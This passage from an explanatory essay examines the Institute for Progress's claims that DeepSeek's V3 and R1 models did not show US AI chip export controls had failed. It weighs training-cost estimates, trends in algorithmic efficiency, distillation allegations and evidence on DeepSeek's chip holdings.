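# The Institute for Progress on DeepSeek and US chip export controls

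## DeepSeek's two models, the US chip rules and IFP's first statements

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models of the time. The company said V3 cost less than $6 million to train. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. After DeepSeek's releases, many people in Washington asked whether those controls had failed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington that works on innovation policy, argued that the controls had come late and had gaps but were right in principle. It said that DeepSeek's low cost was consistent with a long fall in the price of AI, that the company had bought most of its American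 chips legally before the rules caught up, and that a shortage of chips still held it back. IFP concluded that the government should tighten the controls and enforce them better.

The chip rules limit access to compute, the computing power used to build and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, above all the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres and network them into clusters. In the podcast *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure* (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025), Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology policy, said that the compute behind the most advanced models grows roughly fivefold each year. He also said that chips make up more than 80 per cent of the cost of owning and running such a cluster, and electricity closer to 10 per cent. Compute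 is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses.

Training produces a model from data. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Many firms use more compute for inference than for training. Heim and Huang estimated in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025 that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their compute to deploy models. Developers also use inference to generate new training data and to let a model reason at length before it answers. A chip can be poor at training but excellent at inference, which became a problem for the people who wrote the US chip rules.

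### V3 and R1

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Allen traced DeepSeek's skill with hardware to the trading business, where competing firms tune their data centres to save billionths of a second. By mid-2022, before the first US chip rule, High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced on the market, and only four other companies in China had as many.

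V3 is a large language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses only 37 billion of them on any given token (a word or part of one), because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of computation. DeepSeek reports in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

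The famous cost figure comes from the same document. DeepSeek counted 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final refinement, a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025), in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, added that it also leaves out the cost of buying the chips, building data centres and paying a large technical team. The $5.6 million is best read as the marginal cost of one successful run for a company that already had the staff and machines and had already been through the failed experiments.

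DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI had introduced this approach with its model o1 in September 2024, and Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, called R1 the first model to match o1's performance publicly. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that the team started with the base version of V3 and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and the training procedure rewarded correct answers without judging the reasoning. During this training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The output of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so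 the team added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1.

Two points about R1 matter for the chip debate. First, its training requires the model to generate enormous numbers of long answers, which is inference. Second, the published $5.6 million does not include that training. The sum also excludes the development of an R1-series model that produced reasoning used in V3's final refinement.

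### The reaction in January 2025

DeepSeek let anyone download both models for free and offered a free chatbot app. By 27 January, a week after R1's release, the app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. Investors reasoned that if a leading model needed far fewer chips than they had believed, Nvidia would sell fewer. Sheehan and Winter-Levy pointed out at the time that cheaper AI might instead increase chip sales by raising total demand for AI. CSIS noted that Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered by March.

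The political reaction lasted longer. FDD's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025) recorded that the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Some of President Trump's advisers used the label too, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated it on the Senate floor within days, as Liu and Widder recalled in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (2026). The release date added to the effect, because 20 January was also the day of Trump's inauguration. Heim and Huang guessed that DeepSeek had chosen the date to rattle American confidence. They also observed that test results for a preview of R1 had been public since November, so the news was two months old when Washington noticed it.

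Commentators split over the chip rules almost at once. On 29 January, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) set out the case that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. By then or within days, Ball, Heim and Huang, and Sheehan and Winter-Levy had argued that R1 did not discredit the controls. IFP later took the same view.

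### The chip rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The rule set two thresholds, one for a chip's total processing power and one for the speed of its links to other chips. Link speed matters because the thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results. A chip that exceeded both thresholds could not be exported to China. The ban covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, which was the company's leading AI chip from 2022 to 2024.

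Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017, and assumed Nvidia would need years to design a product that passed one of the two tests. They were wrong, Allen's account for CSIS explains, because Nvidia builds spare capacity into its chips and can blow tiny electrical fuses after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. It used the same fuses to slow the A100's links, left the processing power untouched, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, took minor re-engineering.

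Both chips were legal, and for many purposes the loss in performance was small. Heim and Huang judged that the H800 performs much like the H100 for the work DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote their training software so that the chips kept calculating while data travelled between them, which hid most of the delay from the slower links.

Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, dates the discovery a month earlier. BIS did not revise the rule until October 2023, when it changed the thresholds so that slow links no longer exempted a chip from the ban. In the intervening year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though that sum includes some chips with little use in AI. By IFP's count, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months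 before the ban.

Nvidia responded to the revision with the H20. Its computing performance is 6.7 times worse than the H100's, according to the RAND commentary, so it is a weak chip for training. Inference, which means running a finished model, depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed, because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The H20 has fast memory, and IFP put it 20 per cent ahead of the banned H100 on inference tasks. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, when sold separately. The rule did not cover memory already packaged with a chip, and the H20 stayed on sale.

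Two more rules followed in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. One required chip factories to check their customers more carefully. It came after reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had made at least hundreds of thousands of controlled chip components for the Chinese company Huawei. BIS published the other, the AI diffusion rule, on 13 January. It extended the controls to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and its close allies kept nearly free access to AI chips, China and other countries under arms embargoes got none, and every other country faced a cap on how many chips it could import, with further caps for individual companies. Part of the aim was to stop smuggling into China through third countries.

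A week later DeepSeek released R1. In *Silent Saboteurs*, Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) described American policy as swinging in that week "from extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt". There is some reason to discount the swing, because V3 ran on a chip that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The model was therefore much more a test of the first version of the controls than of the second.

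### IFP and its statements on DeepSeek

Giving Green's *Institute for Progress* (2025) dates IFP's founding to 2022, and Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress* records a start-up grant of $2,215,000 in October 2021. IFP works on the organisation of science, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. It publishes research, advises federal agencies and briefs congressional staff. IFP's *Team* page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders, and states that IFP takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. That policy rules out direct gifts from chipmakers, which had billions at stake in the export rules. Open Philanthropy also funds work on the risks of advanced AI.

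Fist, the main voice in IFP's response to DeepSeek, worked in engineering before moving to policy. According to IFP's *Tim Fist* page, he was a machine learning engineer and then head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, an AI hardware company. He then became a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and security think tank, where he studied AI and compute as matters of national security. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists an interest in using compute as a governance tool. He had therefore worked on chips as a policy tool before DeepSeek made headlines.

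His first IFP publication after R1 dealt mainly with how to power and secure very large data centres in the United States. He and Arnab Datta, IFP's director of infrastructure policy, published this plan on 3 February 2025, completing IFP's *Compute in America* (2024), a series begun the previous June. DeepSeek came up only in passing in the podcast of 4 March. According to the automatic transcript, Datta said that DeepSeek's chief executive had named access to compute as the company's main obstacle. IFP gave its detailed response in March and April 2025, after the first wave of commentary had passed.

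On 17 March IFP published its advice to the White House on a national AI Action Plan, in a submission dated 15 March. IFP (2025) covered six areas, the last of which was export controls. It described DeepSeek mostly as a competitor in freely available models, with about 15 million downloads in a month compared with about 30 million for the American company Meta.

The fullest statement came on 8 April, when Fist testified at a House science subcommittee hearing titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Fist (2025) rejected the Sputnik comparison as "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". He argued that Sputnik was a leap in capability, while DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. The Soviet Union had also built its satellite with its own technology and kept it secret, whereas DeepSeek gave its models away and relied on Nvidia's chips and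 on methods that American researchers had pioneered. His main policy conclusion was that, because of this reliance, export controls gave Washington leverage and, despite their gaps, were "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity in AI. He also criticised the government for being surprised, since DeepSeek's research was public and its use of American chips was known.

A week later, on 15 April, IFP applied the argument to a pending sale in *The H20 Problem*, which urged the government to stop Chinese orders for about 1.3 million H20s. The paper presented the late ban on the H800 as one of several similar failures. In another, Huawei stockpiled a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory after plans to restrict it leaked almost six months early. The paper gives V3's training time as four months, but 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips come to about 57 days.

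## Whether DeepSeek broke the trend in training costs

Two of Fist's three contrasts with Sputnik are beyond dispute, since DeepSeek gave its models away and relied on American technology. His estimate that DeepSeek trailed the best American models by about eight months is harder to establish, as is the related claim that V3 cost roughly what the normal fall in AI costs would predict. The cost claim matters for the chip rules. If V3 followed the existing trend, Washington learned little from it that it could not have predicted. If DeepSeek had found a way to do the same work with a tenth of the chips, a limit on chips would be much less effective than its designers had hoped.

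### The calculation in Fist's footnote

In a footnote to the testimony, Fist supported the claim by comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. He judged the two roughly equal on standard benchmarks and wrote that Anthropic had reportedly finished training Sonnet about eight months before DeepSeek finished V3. Using an outside estimate of 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP for Sonnet's training, he calculated that it would take three months on about 20,000 H800s, the GPUs DeepSeek used, compared with about 2,000 over the same period for V3. He also estimated that V3's reported cost of $5.6 million was about a tenth that of equivalent American models.

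Fist then compared this gap with the industry's usual progress. He wrote that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold each year, citing one study of algorithms and one of hardware. He concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off the overall cost-efficiency trend". The version of the testimony on IFP's website adds that the cost of training the most advanced models is rising by about 2.6 times a year. Both trends can hold because developers competing to build the best model buy more chips every year, even as matching last year's performance becomes much cheaper.

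The arithmetic supports the tenfold gap. A standard approximation, used in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), is that training compute equals six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, an eleventh of the estimate for Sonnet. V3's training took about 57 days, not three months. Fist's numbers imply that each chip performed about 230 trillion operations a second, but DeepSeek's chips performed about 330 trillion. Because he used the same speed for both models, the error doesn't change the ratio between them.

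If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall about 2.5-fold in eight months (4^(2/3) ≈ 2.5), so a normal decline would have made V3 about 2.5 times cheaper than Sonnet. Fist's own figure for the gap is ten times, and his footnote doesn't explain the remaining factor of four. A tenfold drop would take about 20 months at the trend rate. For it to happen in eight months, costs would have to fall about 32-fold a year.

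The calculation assumes both models were trained on H800s, so better hardware cannot explain any of the difference in GPUs. The 2024 study of algorithms that Fist cited, by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of only 2.1 in eight months, which leaves a factor of nearly five unexplained.

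### What Sonnet cost

Much of the discrepancy may come from the figure for Sonnet, which nobody outside Anthropic has measured. The estimate in the footnote comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch fitted curves relating training compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute it knew, then used the curves to estimate Sonnet's compute from its scores. When tested on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch also gives a looser range for Sonnet, 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would mean that V3 used 3 to 12 times less compute. The lower end of that range is almost on Fist's trend.

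Epoch's method produced a compute estimate 4.6 times too high for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, because V2 scored as well as the curves would predict for a model with 4.6 times its compute. This is only one case, but it suggests that DeepSeek was already getting unusually good results from its chips before V3.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was about four to nine times cheaper. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's figure assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and Anthropic's prices are unknown. Still, Amodei's figure hints that Epoch's estimate of 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP is on the high side, because that much compute would cost about $62 million at DeepSeek's speed and assumed price.

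Amodei also denied that the two models were equally good, writing that Sonnet remained much better at some important tasks, such as real-world programming. He guessed that V3 was behind by about a factor of two in compute, which would mean an American company could have matched it with half the compute used for Sonnet. He multiplied this factor by the three- to fourfold fall in cost he expected over roughly a year, and concluded that a model of V3's quality at an eighth of the cost would be "totally normal". Over Fist's eight months, the same reasoning gives a factor of five (2.5 × 2), which lies inside both ranges for the actual gap. If Amodei's inputs are right, they explain most of the discrepancy in Fist's footnote.

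Those inputs should be treated with caution because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain if a rival cannot buy chips. Amodei had argued for stronger export controls a few weeks earlier, and he wrote the essay to defend them. A low cost for Sonnet and a low opinion of V3 both help his case, and outsiders can't verify either one. He did give DeepSeek some credit, calling V3 "the real innovation" of the two releases. He singled out its handling of the key-value cache, which stores a model's work on earlier text, and its unusually extensive use of the mixture-of-experts design.

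Amodei also objected to comparing the cost of a single training run with a whole company's spending. According to an unconfirmed report, DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei concluded from this that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies. If so, V3, like Sonnet, was a cheap training run at a company that spent far more overall.

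None of this applies neatly to R1, which came about four months after OpenAI's o1, half the eight-month lag that Fist gave Congress. Amodei argued that R1 came so quickly because training models to reason by reinforcement learning was new. Every company was still spending little on it, he said, and an increase from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a short time any company with a strong base model could catch up cheaply. He expected that to end as spending on this stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. His account is plausible. If it is right, Fist's estimate applies only to V3, and R1 is a poor guide to how far behind DeepSeek was in general.

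### Newer estimates of the trend

Fist's fourfold rate was a reasonable reading of the literature in April 2025. Estimates published since then vary much more widely, partly because they measure different things.

The lower figures mostly come from narrow definitions. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held data and model size fixed and found gains of about 1.6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of running openly available models at a given benchmark score, removed the effect of cheaper hardware, and found gains of about 3 times a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined that kind of evidence with three training estimates and got about 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

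Studies of training compute alone tend to find faster progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and compared it with the compute used to train each model. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the estimate ranges from 1- to 50-fold depending on which family of models they used to calibrate it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which its author says could easily change. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold a year, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It looked at the models that reached each level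 of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025.

The table converts each rate into the reduction it would produce over Fist's eight months. Ranges are in brackets.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Fall in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Algorithms, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute for running models | 2.5× (1.5–7.5) | 1.8× (1.3–3.8) |
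| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, without hardware gains | 3× | 2.1× |
| Fist | Cost of developing a model, with hardware gains | 4× | 2.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute | 6× (1–50) | 3.3× (1–14) |
| Epoch AI | All training compute, a best guess | 10× (2–50) | 4.6× (1.6–14) |
| MIRI | Compute for catching up with earlier models | 16–60× | 6–15× |

MIRI's definition fits DeepSeek's situation best, since V3 caught up with a level that American companies had already reached. By that measure, a tenfold saving in eight months is unremarkable. But the method fits trend lines to very few models, and Epoch AI points out that such lines occasionally produce absurd results, including a 30,000-fold fall per year. The comparison may also be circular, because a trend based on the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 may well include DeepSeek's own, in which case V3 helped set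 the trend it is being compared with.

More fundamentally, a single rate of progress may not apply to all models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had found for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period, and the inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They concluded that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run: the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and data. This result relies on extrapolating from tiny models to very large ones. If it is right, the rate of progress depends on the amount of compute and the older model chosen for comparison, so "fourfold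 a year" cannot be applied to V3 and Sonnet as a fixed rule.

Mertens and colleagues looked for a DeepSeek breakthrough more directly, by comparing the performance of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with what their compute and release dates would predict. They found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, the lowest figure among the ten major developers in the study. Microsoft's figure was about 60. This is evidence against a secret method used across DeepSeek's models. It is weaker evidence about V3, because the figure is an average over the company's models, and efficiency within a single company can vary more than fortyfold. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as R1 and relies on outside estimates of compute for many closed American models.

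The newer work supports Fist's conclusion better than his own arithmetic does. With annual efficiency gains of six- to tenfold and Amodei's allowance for V3's lower quality, a model like V3 should need about seven to nine times less compute than Sonnet, close to the tenfold gap in the footnote. If the gains are nearer threefold, V3 is still two or three times more efficient than expected, which would be a real engineering achievement but hardly a break from the trend. The evidence is not enough to determine which rate is right, but it makes it unlikely that DeepSeek's costs departed from the trend by anything like the ratio the headlines suggested, $6 million against billions.

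### Whether DeepSeek copied from American models

DeepSeek may also have benefited from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In late January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of such training. In this technique, called distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a new model to imitate them. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. The company did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge how much of this output DeepSeek had used or for which model.

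DeepSeek's researchers later partly answered the allegation of copying in material that accompanied their journal article on R1. They wrote that the data for V3's base model came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that they had not added such text on purpose. Amodei took no position on the allegation and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument, so his case that V3 was on trend does not depend on copying.

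If true, the allegation changes the cost comparison because, as Epoch AI explains, researchers who count training compute usually count only the new model and ignore the larger one that supplied the answers. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute. The $5.6 million reported for V3 already excludes the in-house reasoning model that helped to refine it. If DeepSeek also drew on American models, then American companies paid for part of the compute behind V3, and the figure understates what it would take to build such a model independently. The comparison with Sonnet would also be uneven, because Amodei stated that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train Sonnet.

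If DeepSeek distilled American models, that would strengthen Fist's argument that it was following American work, because distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model but helps much less in surpassing one. Such copying would also complicate the case for relying on chip controls, because a Chinese developer could repeat the saving with each new American model it could query, and limits on chip exports would not prevent this.

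## Whether the controls had failed and whether compute still limited DeepSeek

IFP and like-minded writers argued that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 releases did not show that the chip controls had failed, and that a compute shortage caused by the controls was still holding DeepSeek back. People often treat these claims as one, but they need different evidence and are somewhat in tension. If the controls had not had time to work by January 2025, it is harder to argue that they were already holding DeepSeek back.

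Compute is a binding limit on a developer if more of it would yield better results. Having fewer chips than a rival is not enough to show this, because a company may also lack the data, methods or staff to make good use of more chips.

### The argument from timing

Between late January and March 2025, several think-tank writers argued that the controls had not failed. Because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, they reasoned, the model was evidence about the first chip rule but not about the October 2023 rule that banned those chips. Fist later presented this argument to Congress.

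Heim and Huang explained that a ban takes effect slowly because chips already in China keep working, so a company notices the shortage only when it needs to replace or expand its data centres. In January 2025 Chinese companies were running sites with tens of thousands of chips that predated the restrictions, while American companies were building sites with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang called the next round of upgrades "the real test". They expected the controls to hurt the industry as a whole more than any single training run, because serving large numbers of users takes so many chips.

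The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) gave a rough estimate of how long the delay would last. New chips take two to three years to develop and ship, and Nvidia had only just begun to deliver Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Until Blackwell chips were common, a Chinese company could make up for older hardware with clever engineering or by paying higher running costs. The think tank predicted that the American lead would become clear and keep growing as Chinese stockpiles aged. In the same post, though, it wrote that the controls had not yet taken full effect but had "already tangibly undermined" Chinese competitiveness. Its main evidence that they had already done so was a remark by DeepSeek's founder.

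In the RAND commentary, Heim and Ashley Lin put more of the blame on the Commerce Department. They argued that if the department had corrected the first rule sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on something like the much weaker H20. But they overlooked the 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer already owned. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H800 at arithmetic, so 10,000 of them should be faster in total than the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, although they lack the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used to save time. An earlier ban would have made V3 harder to build, but perhaps less so than Lin and Heim suggested.

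Allen, writing for CSIS, was the most critical of the controls' record. He saw some merit in the claim that they had failed to restrain China's AI industry, and attributed DeepSeek's success largely to the flawed first rule. He thought controls could at best slow China down, and only if the US government stopped large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia. Fist also admitted "gaps and flaws" but set no such conditions.

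The argument from timing is a good answer to anyone who took R1 as proof that chip controls are useless. But controls that have not been tested may still fail, and Goujon and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in February 2025 that "the jury is still out". They pointed out that SMIC could still make fairly advanced chips on older machines, that the share of usable chips from Huawei's AI production line had reportedly risen from 20 to 40 per cent in a year, and that Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the equipment. These points are a particular problem for the argument from timing, because Chinese chipmakers can improve during the years the controls may need to take effect.

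A sceptic could also object that this kind of argument lets no evidence count against the controls, since poor Chinese models would mean the controls are working and good ones would mean they came too late and need tightening. The objection has some force against Fist, who did not tell Congress what result would change his mind. Heim and Huang, and the Foundation for American Innovation, made claims that are easier to test, because they said when the effect should appear. Goujon and colleagues expected Blackwell to be the dominant platform outside China by 2026, and reported that BIS officials thought the effect of the controls would become clearer as Blackwell spread.

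IFP's argument would look weaker if a Chinese developer matched the best American models in 2026 or later with mostly Chinese chips, or with the weaker chips that the rules still allowed. It would also look weaker if the lag between Chinese and American models held steady or shrank while the gap in chips kept widening.

### Which chips DeepSeek held

The argument from timing assumes that DeepSeek told the truth about its hardware. If the company trained V3 on smuggled H100s, the problem would be weak enforcement more than a late rule. Allen observed that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, since Nvidia could never legally sell them in China.

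In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which found that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands of then-restricted chips. The numbers came from the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. DeepSeek could have bought most of these legally, because the A100s predated the first rule and Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the rules in force at the time. Only the H100s would have been contraband from the start, and for those SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. The committee also cited criminal charges in Singapore against three people over chips it described as bound for DeepSeek, and a Commerce Department investigation that was still under way.

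The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), published the same month, examined the question from a technical perspective. The researchers had "no technical evidence" that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. They calculated that its methods could achieve the reported efficiency on H800s, but they could not confirm that it had used 2,048 of them. A proper check would require buying the chips, rebuilding DeepSeek's software and measuring its speed, which they thought too slow and expensive to be practical. They suggested looking at a company's power consumption, materials and staffing instead.

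The two findings are compatible because the Virginia researchers asked what one could infer from DeepSeek's published methods, while the committee asked what the company owned. The best evidence on V3 itself is a point that Allen took from the analyst Ben Thompson, that many of DeepSeek's techniques are ideal for chips with slow links, as one would expect if its engineers really were working with H800s. This does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company, and some Chinese media claimed that DeepSeek had used them for R1. In a later report, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that its 2025 investigation had "revealed" training on restricted Nvidia chips, which is more confident than its original wording supports.

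### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

In the Brookings commentary of 29 January, John Villasenor suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress. He reasoned that companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek could not get ahead by adding hardware and so had to find ways to train on less. By his reasoning, once China can make leading chips of its own, it will have both the hardware and the efficient methods.

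Lin and Heim replied that every AI company works on efficiency, and that if scarcity produced better research, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. Allen noted that High-Flyer had been obsessed with computing efficiency before any controls. He also asked how far ahead China might be if it had been free to buy chips. Nvidia could not make enough to meet demand, so any chip sold to China would have been one fewer for other customers, most of them American. The Foundation for American Innovation conceded that necessity had pushed DeepSeek to look for tricks, but doubted that anyone thought Meta or OpenAI would be better off with a tenth of their compute.

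These replies make it unlikely that China gained overall from having fewer chips. But they don't refute a narrower version of Villasenor's point, which Allen accepts, that scarcity influenced what Chinese engineers chose to work on. That work has continued. Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had developed a form of attention, the operation that relates parts of a text to one another, that needs less computation, and that other Chinese developers had adopted it. American companies can also use the published methods, and can run them on far more chips. Heim and Huang argue that the same gain in efficiency lets a small developer match an existing capability and a large one build something stronger.

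Villasenor's argument is also a problem for anyone who denies that DeepSeek was short of compute, because it attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to that shortage. Heim and Huang offered nearly the opposite explanation. They thought DeepSeek had probably found its savings by trial and error on a large stock of chips, including the A100s and reportedly 50,000 H800s. If they are right, V3 is mainly evidence of how much compute DeepSeek had in the past, and its efficiency cannot also be proof of a shortage.

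### Signs of a shortage in 2024 and 2025

Nearly every defender of the controls quoted a July 2024 remark by Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Waves, an outlet of the Chinese media company 36Kr, had asked him in an interview whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. Liang said it had no such plans in the short term and that money had never been the problem. ChinaTalk published the interview in English that November as *Deepseek*.

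He was well placed to know, and had no obvious reason to make American policy look good. But he made the remark five months before V3 came out, while briefly answering a question about fundraising. It shows that he regarded chips as DeepSeek's main difficulty at the time, but not that V3 or R1 would have been better with more of them.

At the April 2025 hearing, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Fist paraphrased the remark as "the only thing holding them back is access to American chips". Liang had not said that chips were the only obstacle. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that Chinese innovation also suffered from a lack of confidence and from not knowing how to organise talented people.

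Liang also estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to reach the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training methods and another two from less efficient use of data. Heim and Huang cited this as a fourfold compute disadvantage. Allen, apparently referring to the same passage, described a two- to fourfold penalty for using the H800 instead of the H100. In ChinaTalk's translation, however, Liang was talking about how well Chinese developers used their compute. A shortage of chips had not caused those weaknesses, although more chips would have made up for them.

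DeepSeek's work to get around the H800's slow links is more directly relevant to V3. The company would not have rewritten its training software to hide a harmless delay, so the October 2022 rule did take up its engineers' time. But DeepSeek removed most of the delay, so the work is weak evidence that the finished model was worse as a result.

The outages after R1's release are a clearer sign that DeepSeek was short of compute. The company had to stop accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it far more likely that it had run out of capacity. Goujon and colleagues collected status figures showing that, between 27 December 2024 and 24 February 2025, DeepSeek's chat service was fully available 98.9 per cent of the time and its service for software developers 93.7 per cent. The strain eased as foreign governments banned the app and American companies began hosting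 DeepSeek's free models.

Still, sudden popularity can overwhelm a company that faces no export controls. OpenAI limited use of GPT-4.5 in the same period because it did not have enough GPUs. Heim and Huang also pointed out that DeepSeek could rent chips from foreign cloud providers, which the rules did not forbid at the time. The outages are good evidence that DeepSeek lacked compute for inference in early 2025, but it is unclear from them how much of the shortage the controls caused.

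### Shortages and Huawei chips in 2026

Stronger evidence came in July 2026, when someone leaked a record of a meeting between Liang and investors. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) dates the meeting to May. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang described them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, Liang attributed all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications to computing resources, and DeepSeek believed that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. If the minutes are genuine, they are far more explicit than the 2024 interview, but a founder raising money to buy chips has a strong incentive to tell investors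 that he lacks them.

According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, most of them delivered in the previous two months. It would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, less than half of the 20,000 H100s and H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated it had in early 2025. Either the minutes leave out some of the chips or SemiAnalysis's estimate, which the House committee relied on, was much too high.

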